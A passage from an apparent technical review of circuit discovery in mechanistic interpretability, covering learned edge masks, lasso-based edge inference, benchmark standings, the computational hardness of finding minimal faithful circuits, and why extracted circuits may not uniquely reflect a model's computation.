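Because the masks change together, training can respond to combinations of edges, whereas EAP scores each edge separately. Training needs many forward and backward passes, but not one for every edge. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that Edge Pruning has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. They also point out that Edge Pruning needs one parameter per candidate edge. That is no problem for 1.6 million edges, but masks for all pairs of Llama's neurons would need the same 400 GB as EAP scores, plus the memory used for training.

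Methods of this kind are also awkward to train. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report that the penalty takes a lot of tuning and that each new circuit size requires another mask. Their own method gets every size from one training run. It learns a score s for each unit, and at each training step it picks a random budget k and sets the masks to

z = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is whatever constant makes the masks add up to k. For example, scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 with a budget of 2 give c = 0 and masks of 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Raising the budget raises every mask, so the circuits fit inside one another like matryoshka dolls. No penalty on size is necessary. Training older mask methods at enough sizes for a comparison cost about 50 times as much.

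In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of attention heads by patching the chosen heads and rewarding drops in task performance. Their method, JuntaLearner, starts with large sets of heads and gradually shrinks them, because a head with a backup can look unimportant when patched alone. In GPT-2 small, the heads that normally copy the name in the Mary-and-John task scored 0.14 on their own, while their backups scored 0.74. Averaging over sets of heads, with some later components held at their original values, reversed the order, giving the name-copying heads 1.16 and their backups 0.60.

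JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on its slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, while patching each of the 1,024 heads separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower than separate patching. With one fixed configuration per model, its rankings were about as good as those from separate patching, so its clearest advantage is speed on large models.

### Inferring edges by regression

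CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, uses neither patching nor gradients of the model. It runs the model forward on a set of texts and stores the activations. Then it predicts each unit's activation from those of earlier units:

xⱼ ≈ Σ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ, for units i that come before j

The regression fits the coefficients A by minimizing the squared prediction error plus λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge. The order of the layers determines the direction of each edge, so the regression doesn't need to infer it.

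Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, using one A100 graphics processor. They counted the edges that each method wrongly added or missed:

| Method | Average wrong edges | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 s |

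The linear version is three times as fast as EAP-IG and about as accurate. Missing edges make up 81% of its errors. However, the comparison uses small networks built to have clean circuits and doesn't include Edge Pruning or any other learned mask.

The edges also share a weakness with correlations because they come from observing the model without changing it. Regression improves on comparing two units at a time because it accounts for the other earlier units in the data. But if two units always rise and fall together, regression can't show which one matters. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

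CircuitLasso's speed is most useful for learned features, which are too numerous to test edge by edge. It took 107 seconds to find the features behind a biased profession classifier on Gemma 2 9B, while the patching-based method of Marks and colleagues took 908 seconds. But this experiment only ranked features at one layer by their effect on the prediction. Extracting a full graph is much harder because, with 32,768 features per layer, each pair of layers has about a billion possible edges.

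### Standings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, allows a broader comparison across four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It ranks methods by CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better). Circuits that matched the full model at every size would give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

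Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published results from the hidden test set. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, and the harder of two sets of school science questions:

| Method | CMD, names | CMD, arithmetic | CMD, science | CPR, names | CPR, arithmetic | CPR, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
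| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – | – |

The CPR and CMD scores can't come from the same circuits. If a curve stays within 0.01 of 1 on average, the area under it must be between 0.99 and 1.01, but EAP-IG has a CPR of 2.08 on the first task. Presumably the circuits for CPR contain the edges with the most positive scores, while those for CMD contain the edges with the largest scores of either sign.

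Combining methods helped. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.85. Averaging three versions of EAP with an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores raised this to 2.43. Another team got some of the best CMD scores by changing how it selected edges and discarding edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training data.

In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution was first on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits produce a much larger difference between the right and wrong answers than the full model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained the masks to maximize this difference. They acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because faithfulness reaches 1 once the circuit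 includes the whole network.

Ranking the methods by CMD gives a very different order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on the public test set, using heads and MLP blocks as vertices. Their totals over the twelve combinations of model and task give an average CMD of 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. In the 2025 results, a random order scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The test sets and types of circuit differ, but the circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, the method with the best CPR, may well resemble the full model less than a random selection does. Matryoshka Attribution did find smaller faithful circuits than JuntaLearner.

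Plain EAP averaged 0.08 in the 2025 results, even though it selects single edges, which gives it finer control than selecting whole components. A researcher who wants to explain what the model does should therefore give more weight to CMD, and the gradient methods, which need little compute, are still competitive on CMD.

### The cost of feature graphs

None of these figures include the compute needed to learn features. Building an attribution graph requires training transcoders before tracing the first prompt. For a model with L layers, per-layer transcoders need L decoder matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder needs L(L + 1)/2 because its features also write to later layers. With 17 layers, that is 153 matrices instead of 17.

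Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The transcoder's 136 decoder matrices contain about 18 billion parameters and its encoders another 2 billion, so it is some 16 times as large as Llama 3.2 1B. Per-layer transcoders with as many features would have about 4 billion parameters. Training the cross-layer transcoder on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

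Saving the model's activations for reuse during training would also have taken about 20 TB of storage. Draye and colleagues compressed them to around 4 TB, which added a reconstruction error of 12.5%. To fit the transcoder in memory, they divide its features among the processors. Once training has made the features sparse, they also save computation by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, this is faster when fewer than about 100 features are active.

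Tracing a prompt takes little compute by comparison. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times ranging from seconds for Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Tracing still takes far more passes than EAP, because each traced feature needs its own backward pass. The limit of 7,500 features per prompt exists mainly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. A full table of edges between 7,500 features has 56 million entries, or about 225 MB at four bytes each. With 100,000 features it would take 40 GB.

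### The reader's time

The result of a search still has to be interpreted. The dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B has over a million features, so Draye and colleagues use a language model to label them. The running times for CircuitLasso and for the method of Marks and colleagues exclude manual interpretation, which required a person to go through between 41 and 71 features and decide which related to gender.

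Finding relevant features takes less work when the question is narrow. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests whether a model that is about to write "an accountant" has already planned "accountant" when it outputs "an". The search for relevant features could be automated because the planned word was known. A feature active at the last word of the prompt counted as relevant if it promoted the planned word, or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. This method found much the same features as a manual search, but it requires knowing the planned word in advance.

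For more open questions, Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt had only tens of words, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, each successful explanation takes about twelve hours of work.

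## Why the smallest faithful circuit is hard to find

A smaller circuit takes less time to interpret, so search methods are designed to keep as few vertices or edges as possible. None of the methods above is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that works. For circuits of neurons, this is partly because the problem itself is computationally hard.

### Four senses of "minimal"

Papers often call a circuit minimal without saying in what sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four. Each assumes a test of faithfulness that a circuit either passes or fails, such as staying within a set distance of the model's output. A circuit that passes is

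- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail,
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail,
- subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it fail,
- cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer components passes.

The example has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its terms are 1 and 0 otherwise.

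v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal terms cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit passes the test if the XOR of its own components is x₂ for every input.

| Circuit | Strictest sense it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | cardinally minimal | the empty circuit always gives 0 |
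| v₂, v₄ | subset-minimal | neither works alone, but v₁ is a smaller circuit |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | locally minimal | every single removal breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₁ to v₅ | locally minimal | the same |
| v₁ to v₆ | quasi-minimal | removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ doesn't |

Hadad and colleagues mistakenly present the circuit from v₁ to v₅ as only quasi-minimal. Removing either v₂ or v₃ leaves the other with nothing to cancel it, so the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing v₁, v₄ or v₅ also changes the output. The full network, however, is only quasi-minimal.

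Sixteen of the 64 possible circuits pass the test. A greedy search tries the components one at a time and drops each one that it can remove without harm. Whatever order it uses, it drops only v₆, because every other harmless removal involves at least two components at once. It therefore always ends with v₁ to v₅, a circuit five times as large as necessary.

### Why the search is hard

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of circuit discovery are hard in multilayer perceptrons with ReLU neurons. A proof is needed because the number of possible circuits, 17 billion in a network of 34 neurons, doesn't by itself make the problem hard. There are also exponentially many ways to connect a set of cities by road, yet simple algorithms quickly find the cheapest.

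Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n. NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

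The basic version of circuit discovery is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy because it only has to be run once. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-complete, by showing that a fast method for finding circuits would also solve a well-known hard graph problem.

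Suppose that among four people, A knows B, B knows C, A knows C, and C knows D. We can build a network that encodes these facts:

- One input neuron has activation 1.
- Each person has a neuron that copies the input.
- Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron with bias −1 that adds up the activations of its two people. It fires only if both of them are present, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- The output neuron adds up the pairs with a bias of −2. The final output is 1 if this total is positive and otherwise 0, so it takes three active pairs to get a 1.

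The full network has ten neurons and outputs 1. A circuit of eight neurons that also outputs 1 must include the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons. That leaves room for three person neurons, so the three pairs can involve only three people. The pairs among A, B and C meet this condition. Any other choice of three pairs involves all four people and needs nine neurons. A circuit of eight neurons therefore exists only if some group of three people all know each other.

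The same construction works for groups of any size. Finding a large group of this kind is the clique problem, which is NP-complete, so finding small circuits is at least as hard.

### Shallow networks and approximate answers

The network of acquaintances has only four layers, one input, one output, and weights of 0 or 1. Restricting circuit discovery to shallow networks therefore doesn't make it easy.

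Some NP-hard problems are still manageable when some quantity k is small. If an algorithm takes 2ᵏ × n steps, a network with a million neurons and k = 10 requires about a billion steps, which is feasible. If it takes nᵏ steps, the same network requires 10⁶⁰ steps. Problems with an algorithm that takes f(k) × nᶜ steps, where c is a constant, are called fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that circuit discovery is W[1]-hard, so it has no such algorithm unless another widely believed conjecture is false. This holds even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its weights and biases, and the size of the circuit are all small.

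If a network has few enough neurons, one can find its smallest faithful circuit by testing every subset of them. This takes about a million runs for 20 neurons, but is infeasible for the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit can also be hard. Adolfi and colleagues rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and a family of fast algorithms that could come within any chosen percentage of it. Using further standard conjectures, they also argue against algorithms that are fast but occasionally wrong, or always right but occasionally slow. Their proof doesn't exclude a fast algorithm that always stays within some fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as three times. They exclude such an algorithm for the related problem of finding the smallest set of neurons that overlaps with every faithful circuit.

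Several other circuit problems are also NP-complete for a single input, including finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output and finding a small set whose patching produces a chosen output. Finding neurons that respond to every input in one set and to none in another is easy, because it only requires running the network and comparing activations with a threshold.

### One input or every input

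A circuit that matches the model on one input may fail on another. Finding a small circuit that matches on every possible input is Σ₂-complete, which puts it in a class believed to be harder than NP. The problem combines a search for a circuit with a check that it agrees with the network on all inputs. Even checking one proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on any input, and a network with 100 binary input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

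One can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle that existing programs often solve well even for large cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the version for all inputs has no such efficient translation, again assuming that the two classes differ. They think this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but fail outside it.

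*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of the gap, though for a model's inputs rather than its neurons. A handwritten-digit classifier receives 16 image blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction. On all 4.3 billion combinations of values, determining every prediction took 15. The held-out inputs didn't include the combinations needed to show that the other four blocks affect predictions.

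### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit

For a single input, a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues describe a binary search that works as follows:

1. Put the neurons in any order, for example by a gradient score. Removing the first neuron, then the first two, and so on gives a series of ever smaller networks.
2. The full network passes the test and the empty one fails, so somewhere in the series a network that passes is followed by one that fails.
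3. Test the network halfway along. If it passes, continue with the later half of the series, and if it fails, with the earlier half.
4. Stop when only two neighbouring networks remain. The one that passes is the circuit, and the neuron that separates it from the other is its breaking point.

This takes about log₂ n tests. For Llama's MLP neurons that is 19, while one greedy pass would need 458,752.

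In the XOR example, suppose we remove components in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁. The circuit passes the test after three removals but fails after four, so the search returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the breaking point. This circuit is smaller than the greedy one because the search removed v₄ and v₅ together. But in the opposite order, from v₁ to v₆, the search returns the whole network, because the test fails after three removals and also after one. Quasi-minimality only guarantees that the circuit contains a neuron whose removal makes it fail, and the other neurons may all be unnecessary.

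Finding a locally minimal circuit takes more tests. Repeated greedy passes will find one, but they need about n²/2 tests in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit when there is no limit on its size. They also leave open the quasi-minimal problem for all inputs.

### Certifying circuits over a range of inputs

Checking a circuit on every possible input is usually infeasible, but checking it on a smaller region may be manageable. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that provably match the model on every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and run a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. If the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than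 a set tolerance, the circuit is certified for that region.

They compared two versions of greedy removal on four image networks. One version removes a component if the circuit still matches on three sample images, and the other removes it only if the verifier confirms a match on the whole region around those images. Both set removed components to zero. The table gives averages over at least 100 sets of three images. "Robust" means the share of sample-tested circuits that the verifier later confirmed for the whole region.

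| Network | Vertices | Time, samples | Size, samples | Robust | Time, certified | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 channels | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 channels | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 channels | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

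(The paper also gives the digit network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All certified circuits are robust by construction, since the method never removes a component without a certificate. It is more informative that sample-tested circuits usually fail on nearby images, and that a few extra components are enough to prevent this. On MNIST, finding a certified circuit takes about 2,000 times as long as finding a sample-tested one.

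The circuits stay similar in size only if the region is small. The MNIST figures are for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05, none of the sample-tested circuits were robust, but the certified ones averaged 28.75 neurons, most of the network. The share of sample-tested circuits that are robust also depends on the criterion. In the table, the correct digit's score must stay within 2.0 of its score in the full model. When the correct digit only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sample-tested circuits were robust.

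Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement values. Neurons outside the circuit could take any combination of values produced by some image near the original. On MNIST, these circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for standard zero ablation and 19.2 for standard mean ablation. Only 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 56% of the mean-ablation circuits passed the certified test.

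The smaller size is less impressive than it looks because a neuron's activation hardly changes on nearby images, so the circuit can leave out a neuron that is vital for recognising the digit. In one run of a further experiment, even the empty circuit passed, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case. Certifying a circuit for such small changes in replacement values doesn't show that it could do the task without information from the rest of the network.

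*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a circuit stays the same if someone adds or removes a limited number of examples in the dataset used to find it. The method repeats the search on randomly reduced datasets and abstains on components whose membership is too uncertain. This addresses instability in the search but doesn't prove that the circuit is the smallest.

### When greedy removal is enough

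Greedy removal fails in the XOR example because adding a component to a faithful circuit can break it. The circuit with only v₁ is faithful, but adding v₂ makes it unfaithful. Similarly, a circuit in a language model can become unfaithful if one adds a head that lowers the right answer's score without also adding the components that compensate for it.

A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to remove that component, everything in C′ was still present, so by monotonicity the circuit without the component would have passed. The search would then have removed the component, which contradicts its being in C.

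Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to match the model for every input in a region and for all replacement values from a region at least as large. Monotonic means that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added. An added component runs normally instead of taking a replacement value, which should only produce a case that the test already covers.

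The proof also depends on a demanding condition, which is that any mixture of activations from different inputs could occur on a single input. If two neurons always have the same activation, for instance, no input gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. The experiments on minimality used suitable regions, but that doesn't guarantee that every mixture can occur. The circuits in the table used zero ablation, so their certificates don't cover subset-minimality.

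With a monotonic test, we can also find the smallest faithful circuit by using "blocking sets", which are sets of components whose removal together breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Suppose a network needs component a and at least one of b and c. Removing a breaks it, and so does removing b and c together, so the smallest faithful circuit has two components, a and either b or c. In general, we collect the blocking sets and look for the smallest set that includes a member of each. This is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it well.

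Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 sets of that size or smaller among 34 neurons, and there would be about 10¹⁶ among Llama's MLP neurons. An incomplete collection of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, greedy removal found a circuit whose size equaled this bound, so that circuit was the smallest possible, provided the test was monotonic.

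### Whether trained networks are easier

The hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks might resemble the artificial network of acquaintances rather than anything that training produces. Structure can also make the problem much easier. The digit classifier that Simas studied was a decision tree, which made it possible to settle the question for all 4.3 billion inputs without running each one.

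The mathematical problem also differs from the one interpretability researchers work on. Adolfi and colleagues require an exact match, and many of their proofs use outputs of 0 or 1, while most circuit papers accept an approximate match in a continuous score. Allowing continuous values makes some hard problems easy and leaves others hard. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. Their vertices are neurons in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so the results are relevant to neuron circuits in language models but don't directly cover graphs of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

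Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, a network might contain many redundant circuits, which would make it easier to find one but leave several competing explanations. They argue that the evidence so far is against such helpful structure, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, and the results vary greatly with the task and settings. They add that ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, although it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

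This evidence is indirect, because a method can do badly on an easy problem. Gradient methods, for instance, make errors on curved functions for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness. A better test would compare each method's circuits with the smallest ones, but that is only feasible for very small networks. The MNIST runs in which greedy removal reached the lower bound weakly suggest that some trained networks are easier than the worst case, though results from a network of 34 neurons are little evidence about language models.

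For large models, the size of a published circuit is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful one. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody has shown that 100 would be too few.

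## Whether an extracted graph is the model's own computation

Those 200 neurons reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, so it is tempting to conclude that they are how Llama makes its verbs agree. But the step from a faithful circuit to "this is how the model does it" needs several premises:

- The circuit behaves like the full model when everything else is ablated.
- The high score is due to the circuit and not to the way researchers tested it.
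- No other circuit fits equally well, and neither does another account of what the circuit's parts compute.
- If the graph comes from a replacement model, that model works the same way inside as the original.

Many circuits reproduce only part of the full model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. It adds that few circuits are at once small, sufficient (able to produce the behaviour alone) and necessary (ablating them impairs the behaviour). The parts left out may handle unusual cases or make the behaviour more robust. Most published circuits could therefore show, at best, how the model mostly produces a behaviour.

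### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined how far the score depends on the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They list six choices behind any ablation test:

- the size of the components
- whether to ablate vertices, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove a signal or restore it
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

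Seven earlier papers had used seven different combinations.

The Mary-and-John circuit had a published score of 87%. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating vertices, which leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. The version of their test that best matches the original hypothesis treats each token position separately, but its median score was well over 100%. Ignoring position lowered the scores.

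Some of these choices change what is being tested as well as the result. Every sentence in the task calls for a name. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name, whereas zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also include whatever establishes that a name comes next. Neither test is wrong, but a paper that reports a circuit for "the task" needs to specify which test it used.

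Other choices, such as how to average over prompts, have no such justification. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Averaging the two percentages gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

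A circuit can also have a good average score if it overshoots on some prompts and fails on others. In some of the tests by Miller and colleagues, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. Such an outlier can arise when the full model's logit for the right name is barely higher than its logit for the wrong one. If this difference is 0.01 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites another study in which circuits did poorly on prompts chosen to make them fail.

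*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the more faithful of two circuits sometimes behaves worse on new prompts. It compared circuits of the same size found by the same search method, using four methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask for each edge. Each method ran 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run. When the more faithful circuit behaved worse, choosing by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the search had already found. Changing the ablation used for scoring changed how often this happened and how much worse the chosen circuit was.

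Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it checks what the parts are supposed to compute as well as where they are. Researchers replace a unit's activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if their hypothesis is right. For example, if a head only signals which of two names occurs twice, its activation on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activation on any other sentence that repeats the same name. If the output changes, the head does something more. The full test is often impractical because it treats every path through the model separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

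OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits that do well under mean ablation but are not fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. The models' weights are mostly zero, which should make their circuits unusually clean, yet in early experiments even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. A circuit that scores well under mean ablation may therefore contain the right parts while the account of what they compute is wrong.

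### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can also test extraction on a network whose algorithm they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxb" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2.

Even for the compiled transformer, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. The model has an edge from its input to an attention head, which uses the edge only for the positions of the characters. Setting the edge to zero removes this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation. It does not belong under patching, because patching in its value from another text preserves the positions: the third character is third in every text.

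Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct answer, but their three search methods used patching or an approximation of it, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test using the same type of ablation for the search and the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of vertices. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, for this program and for one that reverses a sequence.

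This is good evidence that a search can find an algorithm that is really there. But the compiled networks are tiny and lack the redundancy of a trained model. Even on InterpBench's small transformers, EAP-IG got some edges wrong. Recovering the right edges also doesn't show what each part computes. Researchers know this from the program when they use Tracr, but they have to work it out for a language model.

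### Many explanations for one network

In language models, even the set of edges is unstable. *Certified Circuits* reports that EAP-IG's circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures such changes with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50 / 150 = 0.33. The paper distinguishes variation due to the sample of prompts from variation due to the researchers' settings. A larger sample should reduce the first kind, but it can't show which settings are right.

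More data would not help either if several explanations fit the same network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran every subgraph as a network of its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

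They then asked what each neuron in these circuits might compute, with logic gates as the only permitted answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both of its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Both labels fit the neuron exactly. Méloux and colleagues kept every set of labels that was consistent throughout the circuit. They found 536 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the same paper gives 25 instead, without explaining the difference.)

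They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tried two ways of writing XOR:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

This search used a causal test. If some neurons carry the value of "A OR B", then copying their activations from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output from 1 to 0, because changing that value has the same effect in the formula. The search found 159 ways to match neurons to intermediate values that passed every such test, including matches for both formulas. So even interventions inside the network didn't settle which algorithm it used.

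The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the two hidden layers. These are the medians, leaving out networks with no valid explanation:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Labelled circuits | Matches to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. The search undercounted labelled circuits because it covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

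In another respect, the counts exaggerate the problem. A perfect circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as a second perfect circuit, so the 85 circuits are not all separate mechanisms. A two-input logic gate also has only four cases, so it is easy for a circuit to get them all right. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to do, but it is also far larger, and nobody knows which difference has more effect on the number of explanations.

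In their largest example, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, separated out its last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. If the rest of the network has any valid circuit, the whole has at least 3,209. This shows that the ambiguity persists on real data, but the layers they searched contain only a handful of neurons, so it still doesn't show how much ambiguity there is in wide layers.

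Preferring the smallest circuit would reduce the number of candidates, but in these experiments more than one always remained. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a circuit that gives a completely different explanation.

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and illustrate it with a dispute over a method that searches for the directions in which a model stores a variable. Critics objected that intervening on these directions can activate normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics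 posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

The reply is convincing if people use an explanation only on inputs like those they tested. But the comparison with physics fails for new inputs, because the two formulations of mechanics agree in every experiment, while two circuits can agree on a dataset and disagree outside it. Most of the sample-tested image circuits did so when Hadad and colleagues checked nearby images. Anyone predicting a model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation has to know which explanation is right, or at least whether the candidates agree there.

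A claim about the algorithm may also be safer than a claim about particular heads or neurons. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites research in which the same algorithms persisted through training and across model sizes while the attention heads that carried them out changed. The XOR results show that algorithms can be ambiguous too, but in that case almost nothing constrains the network.

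### Perturbing the replacement model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original's output on the prompt by construction but may work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function, a difference that would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. In the Copenhagen graphs, two kinds of transcoder gave paths of different lengths for the same prompt, which shows that the worry is realistic. To test whether the replacement model works like the original, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations and compared the effects with the predictions of the graph or the replacement model.

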